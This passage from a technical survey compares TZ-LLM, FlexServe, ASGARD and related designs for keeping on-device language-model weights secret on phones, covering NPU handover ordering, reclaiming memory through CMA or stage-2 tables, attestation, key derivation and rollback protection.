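A phone manufacturer couldn't copy this design unchanged. The Ascend card has its own memory, general-purpose processor cores and a built-in secret key, and one of its cores runs a small Linux system that becomes part of the trusted code. A phone's NPU normally shares main memory with the processor that runs the untrusted operating system. Even if the NPU rejected every improper command, the kernel could read the decrypted weights from that memory, so the phone would still need TrustZone or a hypervisor to block that access.

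## Switching the accelerator to the protected side and back

A phone's chip usually has only one NPU, and both ordinary apps and the protected model need it. The operating system therefore has to lose access to the NPU when a secret job begins and regain it when the job ends.

It would be simpler to protect the accelerator permanently than to switch it back and forth. *SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) does this by placing the accelerator's control registers in TrustZone's secure memory when the device starts. If the ordinary operating system later tries to use them, the attempt raises an exception, and the secure world decides whether to allow it. On a development board with an Arm Mali graphics processor, image-recognition models ran 16 to 172 times as fast as on the main processor alone. *SecDeep* was designed to protect the user's data and assumes that the weights might be public,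 but the same arrangement could also protect secret weights.

Permanently assigning the accelerator to the protected side suits a smart camera that only analyses its own pictures. On a phone, the accelerator would sit idle whenever the protected model had no request, while other apps had to run on the main processor. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise in which phone makers reserve one NPU core for secure work and leave another to ordinary apps. The reserved core still sits idle between requests, and the protected model can't use the other core for a long prompt.

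TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD instead give the whole NPU to one side at a time. This wastes less of the NPU, but a mistake during a handover could expose the model.

### Why the order of the steps matters

In TZ-LLM, the protected driver switches the NPU to secure mode in three steps:

1. It sets the TZPC to block the operating system from the NPU's registers, and the GIC to send the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
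2. It waits for any ordinary job still running on the NPU to finish.
3. It sets the TZASC to let the NPU reach the secure memory that holds the model.

The danger comes from jobs that the operating system launched earlier, which continue to execute their commands even after it loses access to the registers. If a hostile kernel wrote those commands to copy out the model, only the TZASC would stop them.

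If the driver carried out step 3 before step 2, the kernel could launch a job that does harmless arithmetic for a few milliseconds and then tries to copy the model. While that job ran, the kernel would schedule a shadow job to trigger the switch. The NPU would gain access to the model before the hostile job had finished, and the copy would succeed.

Swapping the first two steps is just as bad. The driver might find the NPU idle, but the kernel, running on another core, could launch the copying job before the driver blocked the registers. The driver would then open the secure memory based on an outdated check. In the correct order, the driver blocks the registers first, so nobody can start a new ordinary job after the check begins.

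An honest operating system should rarely cause a long wait, because its scheduler normally finishes one job before choosing the next. A hostile one could launch a job that never ends, but this would only stop the model from running.

The FlexServe paper describes no such wait, but the IOMMU limits the damage by restricting the NPU to hidden pages while the NPU is in protected mode. A leftover job might read some weights but couldn't write them to ordinary memory. It might still overwrite part of the model, or leave weights inside the NPU for a later job to read. Waiting for the NPU to become idle would prevent both.

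### The return trip

When a secret job finishes, TZ-LLM's protected driver reverses the switch. Wang and colleagues don't give the order of the steps, but the safe order is to withdraw the NPU's access to secure memory before reopening its registers to the kernel. Otherwise, the kernel would have a brief chance to launch a job that copies the model while the NPU could still read it.

Withdrawing access to main memory doesn't erase what the NPU has already read. Many NPUs have a scratchpad, a small, fast internal memory that holds weights and intermediate results. Feng and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data that another program had left in a graphics processor's local memory. In a demonstration, an attacker used it to listen in on someone else's conversation with a language model. The flaw affected graphics processors from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination.

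ASGARD clears leftover state from the NPU by resetting it. The protected virtual machine requests the NPU from the hypervisor with one call and returns it with another. On the return call, the hypervisor removes the four pages of NPU registers from the virtual machine's stage-2 table, disconnects the IOMMU from the page tables that map the model, and resets the NPU.

The hypervisor also has to flush two caches of recent address translations, one in the processor and one in the IOMMU. These caches avoid a page table lookup on every access, but deleting a table entry doesn't remove its cached copy. An old copy in the processor's cache could let the virtual machine keep commanding an NPU that now belonged to the host. An old copy in the IOMMU's cache would be worse, because a job from the host might use it to read the model.

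The host manages the phone's resources, so it can also take the NPU back by force. The hypervisor then makes the same changes without waiting for the virtual machine's consent. To end the interrupted run safely, Moon and colleagues rely on the watchdog in the NPU's driver, which detects when the device has stopped responding.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues describe resetting the NPU when it returns to ordinary use. How much this matters depends on what data remains in the NPU. The Rockchip NPU can use on-chip memory, but Moon and colleagues turned that option off so that parts of a model couldn't remain there. A manufacturer adopting TZ-LLM or FlexServe should find out whether its NPU retains such data, and clear it before the operating system regains access to the registers. Moon and colleagues found the reset time negligible on the Rockchip NPU, so a reset might add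 little delay.

### When a reset cannot be trusted

A reset helps only if the protected side can be sure that it happens. If the host controlled the reset registers, it could replace them with fake ones that did nothing. ASGARD's hypervisor therefore lets the host use the registers temporarily but never take them away from the protected side.

The reset must also clear everything that matters, which varies by chip. On the Rockchip NPU, triggering the reset registers clears all other registers. An accelerator that runs its own firmware may need more, because malicious firmware could survive the reset or preserve data through it. For these devices, Moon and colleagues propose that the hypervisor reload genuine firmware, which then wipes every register and memory cell that software can write. They couldn't do this on the Rockchip NPU because it has no way to load new firmware.

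Even a thorough software wipe can miss traces in circuits that software can't write to, and removing them requires a reset designed into the hardware. Someone with physical access might also tamper with the reset mechanism. An accelerator with a built-in root of trust could address this by providing signed proof, called attestation, that it is in a known good state. ASGARD excludes physical and side-channel attacks from its threat model, so its simpler reset is consistent with its security guarantees. Anyone moving the design to another accelerator would have to examine that accelerator's reset anew.

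### Interrupts that pass through the host

In ASGARD, the NPU's interrupts go first to the untrusted host, which forwards them to the protected virtual machine as virtual interrupts. The host can count and time the interrupts, withhold real ones, and send false ones.

If the host withholds an interrupt, the virtual machine keeps waiting for a job that has already finished, so the model stops running, but its weights stay secret.

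A false interrupt makes an unfinished job look complete, so the next operation starts with incomplete data. This would usually produce a wrong answer. Moon and colleagues also consider whether an attacker could force the incomplete data to take values that make an operation output its own weights. The matrix W in the earlier ShadowNet example had the rows (3, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 5). If its input were (1, 0), its output would be (3, 1, 0), the first row of weights. An input of all zeros would make a layer output only its bias terms, the constants it adds after multiplying.

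Moon and colleagues reply that extracting a whole model this way would be difficult. The exposed weights would still have to pass through the remaining layers, including steps such as ReLU, which loses information by replacing every negative number with zero. The design also supports their claim, since the host can choose when a false interrupt arrives but can't write to the buffer that the next operation reads, and it sees only the final label. However, Moon and colleagues didn't try the attack.

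They suggest removing the remaining risk by having the hypervisor check that each interrupt is genuine, as in *Devlore* (Bertschi, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024), which isolates device interrupts for realms. A simpler check might also work on some NPUs. Because the virtual machine has sole access to the NPU's registers during a job, its driver could read them to confirm that the job had finished before acting on an interrupt.

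Sending interrupts through the host also takes time. The host passes the interrupt to the virtual machine, which acknowledges it and returns control to the host. The NPU driver's code runs only after the host has re-enabled the physical interrupt and resumed the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues found that delivery from the host's interrupt handler to the driver took 3.7 times as long as without protection. Each delivery took only a few hundredths of a millisecond, but small models finish in a few milliseconds, so repeated interrupts can noticeably slow them.

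### Grouping the work that returns to the processor

Many of these interrupts occur because the NPU reaches an operation it can't perform and the main processor must take over. SSD-MobileNetV1, a small object detector, has several branches that contain such operations. Software for running neural networks often completes one branch before starting the next, so the work repeatedly returns to the processor.

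Moon and colleagues reorder the network's operations. Their planner first collects every NPU operation whose inputs are ready, across all the branches, and keeps adding NPU operations that these make possible until only processor operations can run. It then collects the processor operations in the same way, and alternates between the two types until it has covered the whole network. Every operation still runs after the ones it depends on, so the network's output doesn't change. Peak memory use also stayed the same in the four models that benefited.

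| Model | Exits to the host, before and after grouping | Change in running time against no protection, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 → 2 | +3.47% → −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 → 10 | +2.11% → +0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 → 16 | +15.16% → +6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 → 20 | +33.88% → +3.26% |

The protected SSD-MobileNetV1 was slightly faster than the unprotected one, probably because of the better ordering. The unprotected version might gain from grouping too. Lite Transformer, a small language model for phones, benefited most because its runs are so short that each exit took a large share of the time.

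Grouping did not help MobileNetV1 or InceptionV3, which lack the parallel feature extractors found in the other models. It would probably help a large language model only a little, because each layer needs the previous layer's output and the planner can't combine work across layers.

### How long a switch takes

The published times differ by a factor of about a thousand, though they don't measure exactly the same thing:

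| Method | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete drivers | Detaching the NPU from one driver and attaching it to the other | 32 ms |
| FlexServe | Changing the NPU's mode | 0.21 ms |
| ASGARD | Assigning or releasing the NPU, with a reset on release | A few hundredths of a millisecond |

All three figures come from boards with closely related Rockchip chips, so the hardware explains little of the difference. Setting the NPU's power and clock speed again and registering it with Linux takes most of the 32 ms. FlexServe and ASGARD do not change those settings.

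They also avoid rebuilding the IOMMU's page tables at every switch. Setting up the tables for 8 GB of memory took 435 ms in Wu and colleagues' system, about the same as on an unprotected system, so the 0.21 ms doesn't include that work. ASGARD prepares its entries when the virtual machine starts. After that, the hypervisor needs only one register write to point the IOMMU to them.

The difference becomes important if the NPU changes sides often. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with seven large weight matrices. If each matrix multiplication is one NPU job, a single token needs 32 × 7 = 224 jobs. One switch per job would add

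- 224 × 32 ms ≈ 7.2 seconds per token with two complete drivers, or
- 224 × 0.21 ms ≈ 0.05 seconds per token at FlexServe's speed.

Returning the NPU to ordinary apps after every job would add a second switch and roughly double both figures. Prefill also passes through all 224 matrices, so the 7.2 seconds would delay the first token too. With two complete drivers, the model would have to keep the NPU for the entire answer, and a camera app would have to wait.

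Matrices that share an input could be grouped under a single switch. In each layer, three of the seven matrices produce the attention mechanism's queries, keys and values from the same input, and two others in the next part of the layer also share an input. Grouping them would reduce the number of switches from 224 to 128, but with two complete drivers, those switches would still add 4.1 seconds per token.

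FlexServe's switching time is also small compared with other unavoidable work. Wu and colleagues measured 1.28 ms to launch an NPU job with protection and 1.26 ms without it. ASGARD's switching time matters even less because its virtual machine can keep the NPU for a whole request instead of switching for every job.

Wang and colleagues found that switching took 1.6% to 2.7% of TZ-LLM's time to first token and 2.3% to 5.7% of its decoding time. These figures cover the *smc* calls for shadow jobs and the changes to the TZASC, TZPC and GIC. The share is probably larger in decoding because each job processes only one token and finishes sooner, while the switch takes just as long.

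### Running other apps alongside the model

Wang and colleagues tested real sharing by running a language model alongside an ordinary app that used the NPU continuously. One app detected objects in pictures with YOLOv5, and another classified pictures with MobileNet. The researchers paired each app with a small and a large language model, using a 512-token prompt and keeping all the weights in secure memory so that loading wouldn't affect the result.

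Both programs slowed down when they had to share one NPU. Moving the language model to the secure world slowed the apps by at most a further 3.8% and the language model by at most a further 3.0%, compared with the same pair of programs sharing the NPU entirely within the ordinary operating system.

These good results support TZ-LLM's decision to switch for every job. But they measure throughput, so they don't show whether a long secret job occasionally delayed a camera frame. Two image-recognition apps are also a small sample of what people run on their phones.

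### Dividing the NPU in space

When secret and ordinary jobs take turns on the NPU, a job too small to fill it leaves part of it unused. Feng and colleagues found that most of the models they examined used less than half the computing power of a core in a TPU, Google's AI accelerator. Their design, sNPU, lets secret and ordinary jobs run on the same NPU at the same time.

It adds one bit to each core and each scratchpad line to mark them as secure or non-secure. A core can read only the lines in its private scratchpad whose mark matches its own. It can write to any line there, but writing replaces the old contents and changes the mark. An ordinary job therefore can't read weights that a secret job left behind, even if nobody has cleared them. Where several cores share a scratchpad, ordinary cores can neither read nor write secure lines, and only a special secure instruction can release those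 lines. The cores also check the mark on data they receive from each other.

Feng and colleagues compared this with two alternatives that need less new hardware. The first, clearing the scratchpad at every task switch, slowed models by about 25% at the finest level of switching, in the middle of a layer, because the NPU had to save the interrupted task's data and reload it later. TZ-LLM avoids most of that overhead by letting each job finish before it switches. The second alternative was a fixed division of the scratchpad. Having less space hurt AlexNet and BERT but hardly affected MobileNet, so no single division suited every pair of models.

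sNPU's own checks caused no measurable slowdown and needed only about 1% more on-chip memory. But Feng and colleagues built it on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, using an open-source NPU design that they could modify. The extra bits and the circuits that check them have to be part of the NPU when it is manufactured, so a software update can't add them to phones already in use.

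## Taking memory from the operating system and returning it

The protected model also needs memory, but on most phones other software is already using much of it. Wu and colleagues started a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory and found 8.83 GB in use before they had opened any apps. The remaining 7 GB or so would not hold Llama-3-8B's 8 GB of weights, so Android would first have to discard or compress some of what is in memory.

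A manufacturer could reserve the memory permanently when the phone starts, as is usual for secure worlds. The model would always have room, but ordinary apps would lose half the phone's memory. Wu and colleagues rule this out because phones already use most of their memory to keep the data and code of commonly used apps ready. *virtCCA* (2023), a design for protected virtual machines on Arm chips, does reserve a fixed block at start-up. A fixed block is easier to justify on a server bought to run such machines than on a phone whose owner asks an assistant a few questions a day.

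TZ-LLM and FlexServe instead take memory from the operating system when a request arrives and return it later. They do this in very different ways because they use different barriers.

### Clearing a contiguous stretch

TZ-LLM relies on the TZASC, which can protect at most eight regions of memory on its chip. Li, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *TwinVisor*, explain that the controller defines each region by a base address and a top address. It cannot exclude pages within a region, so an app would lose access to any of its pages that lay inside one. Eight gigabytes is about two million pages of 4 KB, and on a busy phone many of the pages in any stretch of that size belong to apps.

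Wang and colleagues clear the stretch with Linux's contiguous memory allocator (CMA). When the phone starts, CMA marks out a large region. Apps can use the region in the meantime, but only for pages that the kernel is able to move. When the model needs the space, the kernel does the following for each occupied page:

1. It allocates a free page outside the region.
2. It removes the old page from the app's page table.
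3. It copies the contents to the new page.
4. It enters the new page in the app's page table.
5. It gives the old page to CMA.

The app keeps working because its virtual addresses stay the same, but the copying takes time. Under heavy memory use, Wang and colleagues cleared 1.9 GB a second, taking up to 4.2 seconds for 8 GB. Four threads doubled the speed to 3.8 GB a second.

Linux developers are adopting a similar method for video. *TEE subsystem for protected dma-buf allocations* (Wiklander, September 2025) presents code that can take memory from CMA while the device is running and have the secure world protect it. The code is intended for secure video playback, secure recording and trusted displays, and Wiklander's pull request (2025) proposed it for Linux 6.18. Video buffers are far smaller than 8 GB of weights, so success with video would not prove that the method works for a language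 model.

### Growing and shrinking at one end

TZ-LLM can claim the 8 GB gradually because it loads the weights in the order the model uses them, while the computation runs. Each time the model needs room for more weights, the secure operating system requests a block from CMA directly after the previous one, then raises the region's top address to include it.

After the model answers, the region shrinks from the same end. The secure operating system wipes the last block, lowers the region's top address and returns the block to CMA. It therefore releases the weights of layer 32 before those of layer 31, and the remaining memory stays contiguous. The early layers stay in memory longest, which helps the next request because it starts with layer 1.

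A second region holds the temporary data, with the fixed-size activation buffers at the bottom and the KV cache above them, where it can grow.

Resizing TrustZone regions was much more complicated in TwinVisor, which runs protected virtual machines on servers. *virtCCA* reports that the code for resizing makes up more than half of TwinVisor's trusted code and that resizing slows programs that use memory or input and output heavily. Virtual machines can start and stop in any order, whereas a language model always uses its layers in the same order. Wang and colleagues used this fixed order and needed only 62 new lines in the secure operating system to map CMA memory, plus 50 to reconfigure the TrustZone controllers.

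This simplicity depends on having one model. Suppose a phone loads an assistant and then a translation model above it in the same region. If the phone needs the assistant's memory back first, the secure operating system must copy the translation model downwards, because the TZASC doesn't allow a hole in a region. Giving each model its own regions would avoid the copying but would soon use up the eight available.

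### What a lying kernel could do

The untrusted kernel runs CMA, so it chooses which block to offer. Suppose the region ends at the 5 GB mark and the model needs another 100 MB. A kernel that behaves correctly offers the block starting at 5 GB, but a hostile one might offer a block at 12 GB.

If the secure operating system accepted this and raised the top address by 100 MB, it would protect the memory just above 5 GB. But the inference program would put its decrypted weights at 12 GB, where the kernel could read them. The kernel could also offer memory belonging to the secure operating system, so that loading the weights would overwrite trusted code. Or it could offer a block that already held part of the model, and the new weights would replace the old ones.

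TZ-LLM prevents all of this with one comparison. The secure operating system checks whether each block starts where the region ends and rejects any that doesn't. A manufacturer should probably also set a maximum size for the region, so that a series of correctly placed blocks can't extend it into other secure memory.

The kernel can still offer the right block while an app is using it. The app will probably crash when the block becomes secure, but the kernel can't access the decrypted weights, because the secure operating system protects each block before decrypting the weights in it. From then on, the TZASC rejects the kernel's accesses whatever its page tables contain.

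### Pages that cannot move

CMA can also fail when the kernel is not compromised. The kernel pins a page while a device reads or writes it directly, and can't move the page until the transfer ends. *CMA allocations fail due to pinned MOVABLE pages* (Yescas and Singh, 2025) describes a failure on Android devices in which the camera app couldn't get 254 MB from CMA while a system update was reading large amounts of data. No single page stayed pinned for long, but each time CMA tried to clear a stretch of memory, another page in it had been pinned, and this could continue for seconds. Google's workaround is to try five times with a timeout of 100 milliseconds, but Yescas and Singh still see failures on customers' devices.

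TZ-LLM looks more vulnerable to this problem than the camera. CMA can allocate the camera's memory anywhere in a region, but TZ-LLM's next block has to start where the last one ended, so one pinned page there delays every block after it. Wang and colleagues simulated a busy phone with *stress-ng*, a program that fills memory and runs tests on it. This forces CMA to move many pages but probably pins few of them. TZ-LLM also needs a much larger region than usual. Yescas and Singh say a typical region is over 2 GB, or 20% of memory, whereas an 8 GB model would need half the memory of a 16 GB phone.

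A proposed change to Linux would make CMA faster and more reliable. Corbet (2025) explains in *The guaranteed contiguous memory allocator* that the kernel would fill the reserved region only with spare copies of file data. It could then discard them immediately instead of moving them, and it could always supply memory up to the size of the region. Baghdasaryan (2025) posted a second version of the code in October 2025 and noted in *Guaranteed CMA* that nothing could pin this memory.

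However, apps couldn't keep their own working data in the region. With 8 GB set aside on a 16 GB phone, everything except file copies would have to fit in the other half. This would be better than leaving the memory empty, but apps that need a lot of working memory might perform almost as badly as under a permanent reservation.

### Hiding pages one at a time

FlexServe can use any free pages, wherever they are, because its hypervisor protects memory with page tables. It takes memory in three steps:

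1. An ordinary background process, the Flex-Mem daemon, requests memory from the kernel as any app would and pins it.
2. The hypervisor deletes those pages from the kernel's stage-2 table and from the IOMMU tables of every device except the NPU.
3. The secure operating system maps the pages into the inference program's address space.

The kernel treats the daemon as a process that uses a lot of memory. It can therefore count that memory and request some of it back with its normal methods, even though it can no longer read its contents.

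FlexServe doesn't need to check whether pages are contiguous. If the kernel offers an unexpected page, the hypervisor hides it. The hypervisor would still have to reject a page it had already hidden, because otherwise two parts of the model could be put in the same page and overwrite each other.

On a 16 GB board with 8 GB already in use, Wu and colleagues took 0.57 seconds to allocate 8 GB this way and 6.44 seconds with CMA. Ordinary unprotected allocation took 0.56 seconds, so hiding the pages added almost no time. The comparison somewhat understates how fast CMA can be, because Wang and colleagues sped it up by using several threads. At their best speed of 3.8 GB a second, allocating 8 GB would take 2.1 seconds, still almost four times as long as in FlexServe.

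Page-by-page protection doesn't increase the phone's total memory. When Wu and colleagues raised the background load to 10 GB, the board had to start moving data to storage to make room for an 8-billion-parameter model, and FlexServe slowed down too.

### Who decides which pages to return

When other apps need memory, the kernel sends the daemon the number of pages to free. The daemon passes the number to the secure world, where the inference program chooses the pages. Neither side could make the whole decision well, because the kernel lacks information about what each hidden page contains and the inference program lacks information about how much memory the phone needs.

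The inference program can release activations as soon as a request ends. It releases weights starting with the last layers, for the same reason as TZ-LLM. The KV cache is harder to release because the phone has no other copy of it, and the model would have to process the conversation again to rebuild it. For Qwen3-8B, the cache reaches a gigabyte after about 7,000 tokens. FlexServe therefore encrypts the least recently used parts of the cache and writes them to flash storage before releasing their pages.

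FlexServe doesn't need to save the weights, since storage already holds an encrypted copy, but it must erase them before the kernel can read the page. It often postpones the erasure. The kernel's records show the page as returned, but the hypervisor keeps it out of the stage-2 table. To reuse the page, the kernel sends a request to the hypervisor, which fills the page with the new contents before making it accessible. A hostile kernel can't skip this request because it can't access the page without the hypervisor.

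Postponing the erasure avoids writing to the same page twice. Wu and colleagues measured FlexServe returning 8 GB in 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for CMA, which erases everything immediately. FlexServe is faster partly because it leaves some of the work for later.

### Switching the protection off

FlexServe can turn off its stage-2 table once the inference program has released all its protected memory and the NPU. While the table is off, an attacker might edit the hypervisor so that it leaves a few pages visible the next time it hides a model.

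The hash check at EL3, which covers the stage-2 table as well as the hypervisor's code, would detect such a change when the next request arrives. The kernel can read the hypervisor in the meantime, but this does no harm because the hypervisor contains no secrets.

Because erasure is postponed, a page that the kernel has taken back but not yet reused may still contain weights, which the kernel could read with the table off. FlexServe would have to erase every such page before turning the table off. Wu and colleagues don't mention this step in their account of the switch. Anyone who builds the design should check for it, because leaving it out would expose the model even if the attacker couldn't alter the hypervisor.

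### The dispute over stage-2 tables

*TZ-LLM* and *FlexServe* come from the same institute in Shanghai and share two authors, Jinyu Gu and Zhichao Hua, but they reach opposite conclusions about stage-2 tables. Wang and colleagues considered and rejected them for two reasons.

They first object that the tables slow every app. When a translation isn't in the processor's cache, the processor has to look it up in the page tables. With one four-level table, this takes four reads from memory. With a second four-level table, the processor also has to translate the address of each entry it reads and then the final address, so the lookup takes up to 24 reads. Wang and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.0% and a maximum of 9.8% on Geekbench, a common set of performance tests.

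They ran this test with 4 KB entries. A single entry can cover a larger block, typically 2 MB, which speeds up lookups, but hiding even one page in the block forces the hypervisor to replace that entry with 512 small ones. Android's *Huge Pages* confirms that large blocks significantly improve speed and are hard to find in fragmented memory. An Android KVM patch rebuilds the large entries when a virtual machine shuts down and returns its memory to the host, and FlexServe's hypervisor could do the same.

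To avoid slowing other apps, FlexServe turns off the stage-2 table when the model is idle. Wang and colleagues had anticipated this and pointed out that the phone must then erase all the protected memory. With FlexServe, a phone therefore can't keep some layers loaded to start the next answer sooner without slowing other apps. TZ-LLM can keep layers loaded without a stage-2 table, though they still take up memory.

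The second objection is that stage-2 tables don't stop DMA. Trusted software must supervise the IOMMU to block it. This adds privileged code and extra work whenever the kernel changes a device's access to memory. FlexServe supervises the IOMMU, so the attack that Wang and colleagues describe would fail. Wu and colleagues argue that the added delay is very small because the kernel rarely changes the registers that locate the IOMMU's tables.

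That argument applies better to the registers than to the tables. FlexServe also stops the kernel from writing to the tables, which some drivers change far more often than the registers. The tests of ordinary apps in the next table of results mostly exercise the processor and memory, so they wouldn't show a slowdown in storage or networking.

The objection about extra code also still applies. In ASGARD, IOMMU support accounted for nearly all of the 2,200 lines added to the hypervisor. In May 2026, Linux developers were still working on the problem for Android's type of protected hypervisor, with a patch that gives the IOMMU its own copy of the host's stage-2 table. In an exchange with Gunthorpe (2026), the developer Mostafa Saleh listed the conditions under which the host and the IOMMU could share a single table, starting with a common format and page size.

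### Comparing the effects on other apps

| Test | Memory load | With CMA | With stage-2 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geekbench, by Wang and colleagues | Not stated | Up to 6.7% slower, during prefill only | 2.0% slower on average, 9.8% at worst, whenever the table is on |
| SQLite, by Wu and colleagues | 3 GB database, with 8 GB allocated in the background | Each access takes up to 3.27 times as long | Up to 1.31 times as long |
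| SPEC CPU, by Wu and colleagues | 8 GB, the paper's default | Not reported | 2.46% slower on average |

The two teams report similar average overhead for a stage-2 table. Their results for CMA differ much more, and differences in test setup probably explain much of that gap.

For the Geekbench test, Wang and colleagues repeatedly claimed the memory, ran prefill and released everything, which is harsher than normal use. But they don't say how full the memory was. CMA takes little time when few pages have to be moved, so a lightly loaded board would show a smaller slowdown. Their baseline also ran a language model, so the 6.7% excludes any slowdown that an unprotected model would also cause.

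Wu and colleagues chose a test that exposes CMA's weakness. SQLite, a small database program, kept 3 GB of data in memory and constantly read from 1 GB of it, while CMA moved pages and competed for the same memory bandwidth. The baseline had no model in the background. A photo library or a large game might behave like this, but many apps use much less memory.

The better choice for other apps also depends on how long the model stays loaded. On Wang and colleagues' board, prefill for the 512-token prompt in the Geekbench test would take about 13 seconds with the NPU. Slowing other apps by 6.7% for that long loses them about 0.9 seconds of work. A stage-2 table that slows them by 2.0% takes 44 seconds to cause the same loss. FlexServe would therefore cause a larger total loss if it kept a model loaded all afternoon. Few people would notice such a small slowdown, though, whereas someone using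 a memory-hungry app on a full phone might well notice CMA's short burst of copying.

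## Delivering, storing and loading the model

Once the protected side has memory, it must load the model. The weights start on the company's server and pass through a network connection, a file system and a flash chip, all of which the untrusted operating system controls. The company encrypts the weights before sending them, so their secrecy depends on which software can obtain the decryption key.

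### Checking the phone before sending the model

A company's server can't directly check what is running on a customer's phone, and a hostile operating system could impersonate a protected virtual machine. Secure boot prevents a phone from starting unapproved software, but it doesn't prove this to a remote server. The server needs attestation, which is signed proof of the phone's software and hardware.

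Moon and colleagues describe five stages in ASGARD, from switching on the phone to answering a request:

1. *Secure boot.* The bootloader verifies the file that contains the host kernel and the hypervisor.
2. *Creating the virtual machine.* The host supplies the machine's kernel and files and could have altered them, so the machine starts only if they carry the model provider's signature. The platform secretly gives it an attestation key, for signing proofs about itself, and a sealing key, for encrypting data that it will need later.
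3. *Delivering the model.* The virtual machine and the provider's server agree on an encryption key, and the server uses the attestation key to confirm that it is dealing with a genuine protected machine. It then sends the model over the encrypted connection.
4. *Assigning the NPU.* The hypervisor gives the virtual machine access to the accelerator.
5. *Answering requests.* The host passes in an input and receives the final result.

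Before shutting down, the virtual machine encrypts the model with its sealing key and lets the host store the encrypted copy. The key stays the same across restarts, so the virtual machine can decrypt the copy next time without contacting the server.

Moon and colleagues call the exchange in stage 3 "standard" and don't specify its messages. Android's *VM Remote Attestation* describes a service that could supply the proof. The provider sends a challenge, typically a new random number, and the protected virtual machine passes it to the service. A server run by Google or another trusted party has already verified a small helper virtual machine, which checks the record of how the protected machine started and issues a certificate. The certificate includes the challenge, so an attacker can't reuse an old one. It also states whether every stage started in normal rather than debugging mode, and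 lists each software component with its version number, a hash of its code and a hash that identifies its signer.

The certificate also covers a public key, and only the protected machine has the matching private key. Otherwise, the host could forward a genuine certificate but substitute its own key in the exchange, and then read the model the server sends. If the protected machine signs its part of the exchange with the private key, the host can carry the messages but can't read the model.

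A successful start doesn't replace this check. According to Android's *pVM DICE Chain*, the virtual machine's own start-up code adds to the record but doesn't fully verify that the record began in the chip's permanent start-up code. Remote attestation does verify this, but Android's attestation service supports only virtual machines that run Microdroid, Google's small version of Android. ASGARD's guest uses a cut-down Microdroid kernel with different programs, so it probably wouldn't qualify without changes to the service.

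The TrustZone designs specify less of the delivery process. In FlexServe, an app can verify the inference program before sending it a prompt, but Wu and colleagues don't describe a similar check by the company that supplies the weights. Wang and colleagues don't discuss attestation for TZ-LLM or explain how the decryption key first reaches the phone. A manufacturer could install the key in the factory or use the method that Mao and colleagues describe for Amulet. In Amulet, the phone downloads an encrypted model and uses attestation to import the key directly into the protected environment. Amulet's method would suit an 8 GB model because the company could encrypt the model once, distribute the same file from ordinary download servers, and send each verified phone only a short key.

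### The chain of keys on the phone

TZ-LLM encrypts the model with a model key and stores both on flash. The model key is itself encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects. Only the secure operating system can use this second key, and it gives the decrypted model key only to the inference program. A thief who copies the entire flash chip gets the encrypted weights and the encrypted model key, but can't decrypt either without the hardware-protected key.

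Wang and colleagues don't say how they derive the hardware-protected key. OP-TEE's *Secure storage*, the documentation for the secure operating system that FlexServe uses, gives a complete example:

```
storage key     = HMAC-SHA256(hardware key, chip ID + fixed text)
application key = HMAC-SHA256(storage key, application ID)
```

HMAC-SHA256 combines a secret key with other data to produce a new value, and nobody can recover the key from that value. Each file has its own random key, which OP-TEE encrypts with the application key. Another phone can't decrypt the file because it has a different hardware key. Another application on the same phone can't either, because its ID produces a different application key.

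All of this depends on the hardware key being secret and unique. The OP-TEE project warns that on some platforms its software can't retrieve such a key, because the chip's maker hasn't published how, and uses a constant instead. Anyone can then decrypt the files. A company should therefore check which key a phone uses, as well as whether it encrypts its storage.

### Forged files

The inference program can't read flash by itself. In TZ-LLM, it sends each request through an *smc* call to an ordinary app, which asks Linux for the data. The app makes these requests asynchronously, so the processor can do other work while the flash chip responds. Linux writes the encrypted weights directly into the memory that will hold the model, which avoids a second buffer and the time to copy from it. The secure operating system then protects the model's memory, and the program decrypts the weights.

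Encryption prevents the kernel from reading the weights, but the kernel could still return the wrong ones. It could supply damaged data, or layer 3 when the program requested layer 4. It could also alter the description at the start of the file, which the program must interpret before building the model. If the code that interprets it had a bug, a forged description might give the attacker control of the program, which holds the decrypted weights.

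Wang and colleagues prevent this by verifying the returned data with checksums, short values calculated from the file's contents. They give few details, but the check has to meet three conditions to work against a hostile kernel:

- The program must verify the data after the memory becomes secure. Otherwise, the kernel could wait for the check to pass and then change the data.
- The expected value must come from somewhere the kernel can't forge it, such as a list that the company has signed. An ordinary checksum stored beside the data would detect accidental damage, but an attacker could simply recalculate it.
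- Each part of the file needs its own check, because the model starts computing before the last part arrives.

OP-TEE uses a hash tree to meet the last condition for its own files. Each node protects one block of data and the two nodes below it, so the value at the top covers the whole file. The program can still check one block at a time.

### Updates, old versions and revocation

A company may need to replace a model that makes mistakes or an inference program that has a security flaw. Wang, Moon, Wu and their colleagues don't explain how to do either. They also don't explain how to prevent rollback, in which an attacker restores an old version, or how to withdraw a model from a phone.

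Old versions of the inference program are the greater danger to the weights. Suppose version 1 has a flaw that leaks the contents of its memory, and version 2 fixes it. Version 1 still has a valid signature, so an attacker might be able to reinstall it. OP-TEE's application key depends on the program's ID, not its version, so version 1 would get the same key as version 2. Making the key depend on the exact code would prevent this, but version 2 then couldn't read anything version 1 had stored.

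Android lets a protected virtual machine read its old files after an update, but not after a downgrade. When the machine first starts, it creates a random secret and stores it in Android's *Secretkeeper*, a service that typically runs in TrustZone. According to Android's *Updatable VM*, the machine can get the secret back only if it is the same instance, its software comes from the same signers and runs in the same mode, and no component has a lower security version than before. Each successful request raises the minimum to the current version. The machine needs this secret, along with another that stays the same across updates, to decrypt its data.

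On a phone without Secretkeeper, Android lets a virtual machine run only the exact software it first started with, which blocks updates as well as rollback. *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026) describes the rollback protection as experimental.

A model stored as a separate file needs its own protection against being replaced with an older version. An attacker could save the encrypted file before an update and put it back afterwards. The file would pass its integrity checks because it is genuine, and it would decrypt if both versions used the same key. This could bring back a face-recognition model that criminals had learned to fool, though it wouldn't reveal the weights.

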